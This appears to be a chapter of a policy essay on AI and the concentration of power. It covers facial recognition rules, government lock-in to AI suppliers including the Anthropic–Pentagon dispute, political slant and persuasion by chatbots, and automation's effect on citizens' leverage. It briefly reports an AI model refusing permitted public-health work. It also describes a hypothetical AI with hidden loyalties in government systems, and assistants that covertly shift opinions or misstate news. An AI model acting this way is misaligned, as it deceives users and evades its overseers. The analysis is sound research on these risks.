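Public opinion on facial recognition is harder to judge because many people know little about it. In a survey of England and Wales described in The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, only about 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it is used. The Metropolitan Police's commissioner says that around 80% of Londoners support it, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Yet a consistent theme of the 13,845 responses to the government's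 consultation was that use should be exceptional rather than routine. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, and a poll about catching criminals doesn't measure support for finding people who have overstayed their visas. Testing the claim would require following the same people as a tool spreads from one use to the next, and none of this evidence does that.

### Bans and their exceptions

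San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and other American cities followed. Some bans were later loosened. New Orleans adopted one in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 amid concern about violent crime, and Virginia allowed local police to use the technology a year after largely prohibiting it. Bans can therefore be reversed, as camera contracts can, and surveillance powers may be renewed when they expire.

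The European Union's AI Act has restricted real-time facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only in three situations:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

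A country must also pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Croydon's cameras would probably not qualify if the watchlist included people wanted for lesser offences.

The act leaves considerable gaps. It does not ban police from searching recorded footage, which can reveal who attended a protest almost as well as a live camera can. It also does not apply to systems used only for national security, which governments can interpret broadly. But European legislators would have to amend the act in public to add a crime to the list, whereas the Home Office extended its watchlists to visa overstayers by issuing new guidance.

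## How governments become dependent on one AI supplier

Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or risky to replace. For example, a government can usually change who is on a watchlist much more easily than it can replace the company whose software searches the list. This dependence tends to build up through purchases that each looked sensible at the time.

### How lock-in grows

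Suppose an AI company offers to sort a benefits agency's claims for almost nothing in the first year, and the agency accepts. The system stores the records in the company's own format. Caseworkers learn its screens and build hundreds of small automated routines on it. The tax office and the housing department connect their own systems to it to stop exchanging files by hand. By the fifth year, the programmers who understood the old system have retired or gone to work for the supplier.

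The supplier then raises its price. The agency can object, but it no longer employs anyone who could run a replacement or judge whether a rival's bid is realistic. Britain's National Audit Office warned in 2025 that the government had too few people with the digital and commercial skills to deal with large technology suppliers.

Users become dependent on an AI model partly by learning its weaknesses, which happened less with older software. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own ways, which users learn over months of work. When they switch models, they have to learn this again, and until then they may trust the new one where they shouldn't.

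### Why links matter more than size

Links between agencies can make a government dependent on its supplier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Moving to a new supplier costs 5 for each agency and 1 for each link between two agencies, because someone has to rebuild and test the link. The new supplier's lower prices save each agency 10 over the contract. If every agency is linked to every other, *n* agencies have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so moving them all saves money overall only if there are fewer than 11 agencies.

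| Agencies | Links | Cost of switching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26 | 40 |
| 7 | 21 | 56 | 70 |
| 10 | 45 | 95 | 100 |
| 20 | 190 | 290 | 200 |

Switching is worthwhile for the four agencies but not for the twenty, even though the new supplier saves each agency the same amount. The difference comes from the links between agencies, since twenty agencies with no links would pay 100 to switch and save 200. Switching stops being worthwhile once the average agency has more than ten links.

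Agencies can get stuck even earlier if each decides for itself. If one of seven agencies left alone, it would pay 5 to move and 6 to rebuild its links with the other six, which is more than the 10 it would save. All seven would gain if they moved together, but none has a reason to go first. The links also let the supplier charge more. With twenty agencies, it could raise its total price by up to 90 before it became worthwhile for them to leave together.

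Real agencies are rarely all linked to one another, and a supplier that exploits its customers may lose future ones. But the example shows how a government can become dependent even if no agency made a bad purchase. Each new link is useful to the two agencies that build it, and neither has to consider how much harder the link makes it for every agency to leave the supplier later.

### What governments have signed

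In the summer of 2025 the US Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth as much as $10 billion over up to ten years. It combined 75 existing contracts, and other parts of the defence department can buy on the same terms. The Army doesn't have to spend the full amount and can leave by ordering nothing more, but how easily it can do so will depend on how much its units have built on Palantir's software by then. Newcomers can displace an established approach, though Palantir, once a newcomer itself, needed a court ruling to do so. In 2016 it won a lawsuit against the Army for planning to commission a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial products.

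Palantir's work for the National Health Service in England began in March 2020 with a £1 contract to help manage data during the pandemic. A two-year, £23.5 million contract followed that December. In June 2023 NHS England awarded the company about £25 million more, without a competition, to continue its existing work until a new Federated Data Platform was ready. That platform connects information on matters such as waiting lists and operating theatres. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won the contract to build it, worth up to £330 million over seven years.

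The last of these awards followed an open competition, and Palantir may simply have made the best bid. But it also had more than three years beforehand to learn how the health service's data worked. NHS England first published the contract with about 400 of its nearly 600 pages blacked out, so outsiders could not properly assess how easily the health service could leave.

AI companies have offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer for Claude. Google then charged 47 cents, and xAI 42 cents. These prices are good for taxpayers as long as agencies can switch suppliers when prices rise. An office that uses a chatbot only to draft letters probably can, but one that has built its casework around the chatbot may not be able to.

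European governments have reached different decisions about Palantir. Staff of the Swiss army advised against its software in 2024, partly because they could not rule out American access to the data. France's domestic intelligence agency first hired the company in 2016, after the terrorist attacks in Paris. French officials have long talked of a domestic replacement, but in December 2025 Palantir announced that the agency had renewed its contract for three more years. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg signed a five-year contract worth about €25 million in early 2025, so the state was already committed to paying when, that November, legislators passed the law that allowed police to use the software.

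### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most informative recent case is the US defence department's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models. In July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. But in March 2026 it still depended on Anthropic for its most sensitive work, because no other company's models ran on its classified systems, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported.

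Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, and that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions.

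On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. He was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and a company essential to it.

The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

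### What leaving cost

Many civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days. The health department announced that it was disabling the tool, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", a step it would ideally have taken before adopting the tool.

The military had more to remove. Its chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to take Anthropic's products out of their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Units could apply for an exemption only if a critical activity had "no viable alternative". Contractors also had to stop using the products on defence work. A lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* said most contractors would struggle to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chain.

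Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes what dropping Claude meant for users. Developers would lose the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its Maven targeting system, which used workflows created with Anthropic's coding tool. Some officials deliberately delayed the change, and one agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war against Iran.

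The department still moved off Anthropic faster than that estimate implied. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that roughly 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier. A spokesperson later confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

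Michael also said that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to call the switch a success, and no independent review has measured what the military lost. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the military platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

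The Pentagon was able to reverse its dependence on one AI model within about seven months, though nobody has published the cost. This is evidence against assuming that every large AI contract is irreversible. But the Pentagon had the president's backing, a fixed deadline and several capable competitors to choose from. The change was also easier because Palantir replaced only the model inside Maven, and the military kept Maven itself. If models become interchangeable, dependence may shift to the company whose platform holds the data, the workflows and the connections between units.

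### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

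On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work by two votes to one. The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", and the ruling does not bar the company from working with the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

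National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features, so a software company that can suspend a customer for not paying, or send out updates, might also count as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, feared that the government could now designate as a risk any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request in November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because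 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who held the leverage

Anthropic had very little control over how the military used Claude after delivering it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, and could not change or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's two limits on military use existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude to monitor Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from the press, if at all.

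A supplier has more influence over the next model, because it decides how to train it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem promptly, and nothing suggests that anyone intended the refusals. But an agency that relies on each new version to keep up with its rivals must accept whatever refusals come with it, negotiate with the supplier or stop using its models.

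The government could threaten far more of Anthropic's business than one contract. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as customers cancelled. The threat did not ruin the company, and the judges noted that its reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The White House kept talking to Anthropic about its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency reportedly began using. The government could therefore exclude Anthropic from defence work and still want its best technology.

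The Pentagon's strongest advantage was competition among AI suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic's talks failed. If Claude had been the only capable model, Hegseth would have had to give way, accept a worse system or use the Defense Production Act. A small country would be in a weaker position because it could not seriously threaten an American AI company's other business.

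### Two transfers of power

When a government depends on one supplier, some power moves from the state to that company. The company can raise prices, decide which features to build and influence what officials see. In one scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, an AI company with a large lead becomes one of the only suppliers of government systems, and its chief executive has hidden loyalties built into those systems. Nothing like this happened in the Anthropic case. The scenario also assumes that government testers would miss the loyalties.

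Power can also move within the state, from legislatures and courts to the executive that controls the combined data. A president who wants to compare tax, health and benefit records normally has to deal with several departments, each with its own lawyers and legal limits. If the records are on one platform run by the executive, he may only need to change the access permissions. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share data with one another and to open unclassified records to officials he designated. Courts and legislators can still forbid a particular use, but they have to find out about it first, and they usually can't inspect the platform.

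The legislature and the courts may depend on the executive for their AI. In August 2025, Anthropic offered its models to Congress, the courts and the executive through the General Services Administration, an executive agency that buys for the government. On 27 February that agency suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive could lose a tool because of a dispute it has no part in.

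Competition between suppliers can reduce the first transfer but make the second worse. It let the Pentagon escape dependence on Anthropic, but it also meant that one company's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from using AI in ways that company objected to. A supplier that refuses acts as a check of sorts on the government, much like an official who refuses an order, but suppliers competing for the same contract have a reason not to object.

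That check has little democratic legitimacy, because a company's executives answer to nobody the public elected, and another company might refuse uses that most voters support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. But the phrase "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the executive branch's interpretation of the law does. A limit set by Congress would bind every supplier as well as the Pentagon, and would still apply if the government changed companies.

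### Which remedies would work

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should buy from several suppliers. He called its reliance on one model a mistake, whatever its disagreement with Anthropic. The earlier awards to four companies show why contracts alone aren't enough. A second supplier protects an agency only if the supplier's system already has security approval and staff know how to use it. Keeping a second system ready costs more, and it helps little if all the models run inside a single platform that the agency can't replace.

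Open standards, meaning published formats that any supplier can use, make links cheaper to rebuild. If the twenty agencies in the invented example connected to one shared exchange instead of to each other, they would have 20 links instead of 190, and switching would cost 120 and save 200. But suppliers will offer features that work only outside the standard, and agencies will want them. Easy connections also help an executive combine records, so an open standard can reduce dependence on the supplier while increasing the power of whoever runs the exchange.

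Agencies also need to own the data model, which sets out what each record means and how records relate to one another. A benefits agency might export ten million rows and find that the definition of "status 7" as "payment suspended pending appeal" exists only in the supplier's software. If the agency owns those definitions, a competitor can use the data without having to work out what the codes mean. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, including by making sure they can move their data and models. These terms are easiest to obtain before the first contract is signed, when the supplier still wants to win the business.

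Agencies can test whether such terms work by rehearsing an exit. An agency could run one service on a replacement system for a week each year and record what broke. With such a rehearsal, the health department would have known its dependencies before it disabled Claude. Rehearsals take staff away from other work, and agencies will be tempted to test only the services that are easy to move. They are most valuable where approval is slow, because a backup that still needs a year of certification can't be used in an emergency.

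The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar data services a legal right to switch suppliers with no more than two months' notice. The old supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable. From January 2027 suppliers can no longer charge for the switch itself. But the act exempts services built mainly for one customer from several of these duties, including the ban on charges, and large government systems often involve a lot of custom work. A government that switches must also still retrain its staff and rebuild the routines they wrote.

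All five remedies mainly protect the state against its supplier. They do little to restrain an executive that controls the combined data, which it would also control if the platform were publicly owned. To check the executive, a legislature could fund the contract only if its own auditor can see the records of searches on the platform. It should set this condition before the agencies connect, because afterwards withholding the money would also stop the benefits, tax refunds and hospital lists that run on the system.

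## When AI assistants become the main source of political information

A company that supplies a government's AI can influence what officials see. If its assistant also answers the public's questions about politics, the company could influence what voters know and whether they notice someone gathering power. Orbán's allies had to take over Hungary's news outlets one by one, but the owner of an assistant can change its answers for every user in an afternoon. How much this matters depends on how many people rely on assistants, whether the assistants share the same political bias, and how much their answers change people's views.

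### How many people use assistants for news

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use an AI chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure comes from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% said that AI was their main source of news.

In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from southern and eastern Europe and parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, while use did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette. The people most likely to ask a chatbot already follow the news closely, so most of them can compare its answers with other sources.

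The survey may understate how much political information people get from AI. Someone who asks an assistant why her rent has risen, or what a candidate did in office, may not think of the answer as news. AI answers also appear in ordinary search results. In Britain, Google shows AI summaries for background questions but not for searches about the latest news.

Many users do not regularly check where an answer came from. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of people) said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

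Asking how reliable a source is is one of the main ways people use chatbots for news in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press has little freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. An assistant could help citizens there get around government-controlled outlets, which would also make it an obvious target for the government.

A company's influence depends on its share of the political answers people receive. Market shares based on visits to chatbot websites are a poor measure of this, because they leave out the answers people get through search engines and phones, and they count a request for a recipe the same as a question about a candidate.

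### Where a slant can enter

An AI assistant's answers can favor one political side without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. If critics of minimum wages wrote more of the model's training text than supporters did, the answer may lean toward the critics. After this initial training, the company trained the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, a stage called fine-tuning. If the people giving the ratings found one side more reasonable, the model will have learned that preference too.

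The company also adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to every conversation. It can use them to tell the assistant to distrust certain claims or avoid certain topics, and it can rewrite them in minutes. If the assistant searches the web before it answers, its choice of sources also affects the answer. An answer based on a trade union's research will probably differ from one based on an employers' federation's.

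An assistant that remembers what its users believe may tell a socialist and a libertarian what each wants to hear. These slants partly cancel out across the population, but they make a slant common to all users harder to find, because users get different answers to the same question.

Governments can press companies to change what their assistants say about politics. China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and the executive branch decides what counts as neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company may give the public the same model rather than train two versions.

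### How xAI changed Grok

The best-documented case of an owner changing an assistant's politics involves Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network, X. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

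That July, xAI changed Grok's hidden instructions to have it assume that some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025). The *New York Times* measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

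Musk had only partial control over Grok's answers. xAI reversed some changes after they led Grok to make extreme or offensive statements. Later adjustments moved it back toward neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

Grok's choice of sources sometimes favoured its owner too. According to SpaceDaily, when one user asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, it looked through Musk's posts on the subject before replying. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk for certain questions but not for most.

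An owner can change an assistant's answers overnight, but it is less clear that he could do so unnoticed. Musk announced his intentions, users complained and reporters measured the shift. However, the *Times* could repeat its questions only because it had the old instructions. If a company changed an assistant's politics by retraining the model and then withdrew the earlier version, outsiders could not rerun that version for comparison.

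### How concentration increases the average slant

Even if no company tilts its assistant on purpose, the overall slant depends on how many companies share the market. We can measure an assistant's slant as the number of points by which it moves its users' average support for a party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the companies' slants are accidental, with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of *d*. If they are also independent of one another, the average slant across all users has a spread of

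*d* × √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

where *w*₁ is the first company's share of users, *w*₂ the second's, and so on.

If *d* = 2 and ten companies have equal shares of users, the squared shares add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The spread of the average slant is then 2 × √0.1, or 0.63 points, because slants to the left and right mostly cancel out. If one company instead has 70% of users and three others have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the spread is 1.44 points. If the slants follow a bell curve, the chance that the average slant exceeds 2 points in either direction rises from about 0.2% to 17%.

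These figures assume that each company's slant is independent of the others', which is unlikely. AI companies train their models on much of the same web text and may face pressure from the same governments. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* found that a model's uniform answers to certain survey questions mostly persisted when the order of the options changed. The paper suggests that models with overlapping training data may share such biases, but it gives examples rather than testing this.

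If the slants of any two companies have correlation *r*, and *H* is the sum of the squared shares, the spread becomes *d* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*). The last column of the table uses *r* = 0.5, which is also an invented figure.

| Market | Spread if slants are independent | Spread if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies with 10% each | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| One with 70%, three with 10% each | 1.44 | 1.74 |
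| One company | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Ten equal companies with correlated slants give a slightly larger spread than the concentrated market does with independent slants. Adding more companies would hardly reduce the spread, because with this correlation it cannot fall below 1.41. Competition therefore protects much less against a slant that the companies share than against one company's peculiarities.

An owner who deliberately slants an assistant by 2 points moves the average assistant user by 1.4 points if the company has 70% of users, but by only 0.2 points if it has 10%. If only one voter in ten uses an assistant for politics, the 1.4-point shift averages 0.14 points across the electorate.

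### How far a conversation can move opinion

Whether a slant of 2 points is realistic depends on how persuasive assistants are. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

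Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Combining the most effective models, instructions and training would shift opinion by an estimated total of about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

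Their findings on who could gain this ability are mixed. Models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive, which favours rich companies. But the researchers took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A small campaign could therefore possibly build a very persuasive chatbot. It would still have to get voters to talk to it, whereas the owner of a popular assistant already has their attention.

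Later experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 participants discuss policies or a charity with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. It moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

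The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

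These experiments were all in text and between strangers, so a friend or a trusted local politician might still do better than an AI. They matter for concentrated power because people with money could buy persuasion without recruiting persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI suppliers may gain power even if every campaign has equal access, because the suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for.

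### Effects on voters, and how long they last

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In 2024 a team led by Hause Lin had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's preferred candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

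Accounts of the American experiment differ on which side gained more. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that the pro-Trump chatbot had the larger effect, and that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

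Most of the effect fades. Roughly a third of the American shift remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the comparison with human persuaders, researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than earlier work.

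*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British results agree on tailoring but not on interaction, since conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. If generic messages work as well, campaigns gain less from AI, because they could already send such messages in leaflets.

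### Influence that nobody asked for

People might ask an assistant to help write a letter, but most don't ask it to change their mind about the death penalty, so experiments with writing assistants are closer to ordinary use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions they expressed in the post and their answers to a survey afterwards.

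Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in 2026 by testing autocomplete suggestions on topics such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. The sample was about 2,500 people, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Participants' views moved by roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even if they did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, which is surprisingly large for a few suggestions, but it does not show how long the change lasted.

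Participants did not realise that their opinions had shifted. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling them about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce its influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that such effects often occur without the writer's awareness. If this holds outside the laboratory, a label warning users that an assistant may be biased would do little to reduce its influence. People who do not notice a slant also have no reason to switch assistants because of it.

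The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a consistent bias. A commercial assistant's slant may be much weaker, or may vary by topic. But a single model can make the same suggestion to an enormous number of people, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

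An assistant can also weaken public oversight without favouring anyone, by being wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, testing the assistants in 14 languages. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

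According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. The sourcing was seriously wrong in 31%, for example because the answer credited a claim to an outlet that had not made it, and 20% contained major errors such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in the BBC's earlier test.

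Companies have since replaced the models in the audit, so the percentages probably no longer describe current products. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, but the details that assistants invented are still errors. Bad sourcing may matter more for power than the other errors, because a reader who is told that a minister has dismissed an inspector can't check the claim if the reference is wrong. Errors that affected all parties at random would at least not help any one party stay in office.

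In the persuasion experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts and had not asked for this difference.

### From experiments to daily life

People in these experiments were paid to talk about politics, and in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. Outside an experiment, someone who finds a chatbot preachy can close it. Many people have little interest in politics, and it is unclear how many would sit through a long, fact-heavy discussion. David Rand, a senior author of both the election experiments and the 2025 British study, says it is hard to get people to engage with the chatbots in the first place, according to Waldron.

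Users also hear from friends, opponents and other media, and can ask a second assistant. This suggests that a single conversation will usually have less effect in daily life than in an experiment. But these other sources may do less to counter small nudges in answers to everyday questions, because users may not recognise those questions as political.

Assistants can also make people better informed. In research that Waldron describes, arguments from a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as people's own internet searches did. An assistant can also give a citizen a usable summary of what a 300-page bill would change in a minute. Even an imperfect assistant may be a large improvement for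 someone whose alternative is a newspaper owned by a friend of the president.

The experiments did not test months of repeated contact, so the cumulative effect of daily use is unknown. Suppose an assistant moves a user by 0.2 points each week and two-thirds of any effect fades within four weeks. If the nudges simply add together, the total levels off at about 0.8 points, and two-thirds of that would disappear within four weeks of the user switching to a neutral assistant. On these assumptions, the assistant's owner has to keep nudging users to maintain its influence and can lose that influence when they leave.

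The fact that persuasion fades offers less protection around an election, because an assistant's owner could slant its answers more heavily in the final week. Voters might return to their earlier opinions within months, but the winner would still be in office.

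## How automation weakens citizens' bargaining power

Voters can remove a government only at elections, but citizens can put pressure on it at any time, because it needs them to work, pay taxes and, in some countries, serve in the army. They can do this even where elections are a sham. In August 1980 shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike. Poland's communist government did not face competitive elections, yet within three weeks it agreed to let workers form an independent trade union, which became Solidarity. The concession lasted about sixteen months, until the government imposed martial law.

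If machines had built the ships, the strike would have done the government almost no harm. Automation could weaken people's bargaining power in a democracy without any change in the law, because they would keep the right to strike but have no work to withhold. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that labour matters because nobody can take it away from people. A government can jail a worker, but it can't confiscate her ability to work.

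Citizens also have leverage because the government depends on their taxes, but a government could stop depending on workers' taxes without losing much revenue. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and the income of companies and investors at 20%. As AI replaces workers, part of the country's income shifts from wages to the owners of AI systems, and the government collects 20 cents instead of 30 on each dollar that shifts.

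| Wages as a share of national income | Share of revenue that comes from wages | Total revenue as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 26% |
| 30% | 39% | 23% |
| 10% | 14% | 21% |

In the last row, workers supply a seventh of the revenue, but total revenue has fallen by only a fifth. If AI had also doubled the size of the economy, the government would have over 60% more to spend than at the start. The companies that own the AI would pay most of the tax, so they would gain much of the leverage that workers lost.

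### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and none of the three can function without people. AI could end this dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

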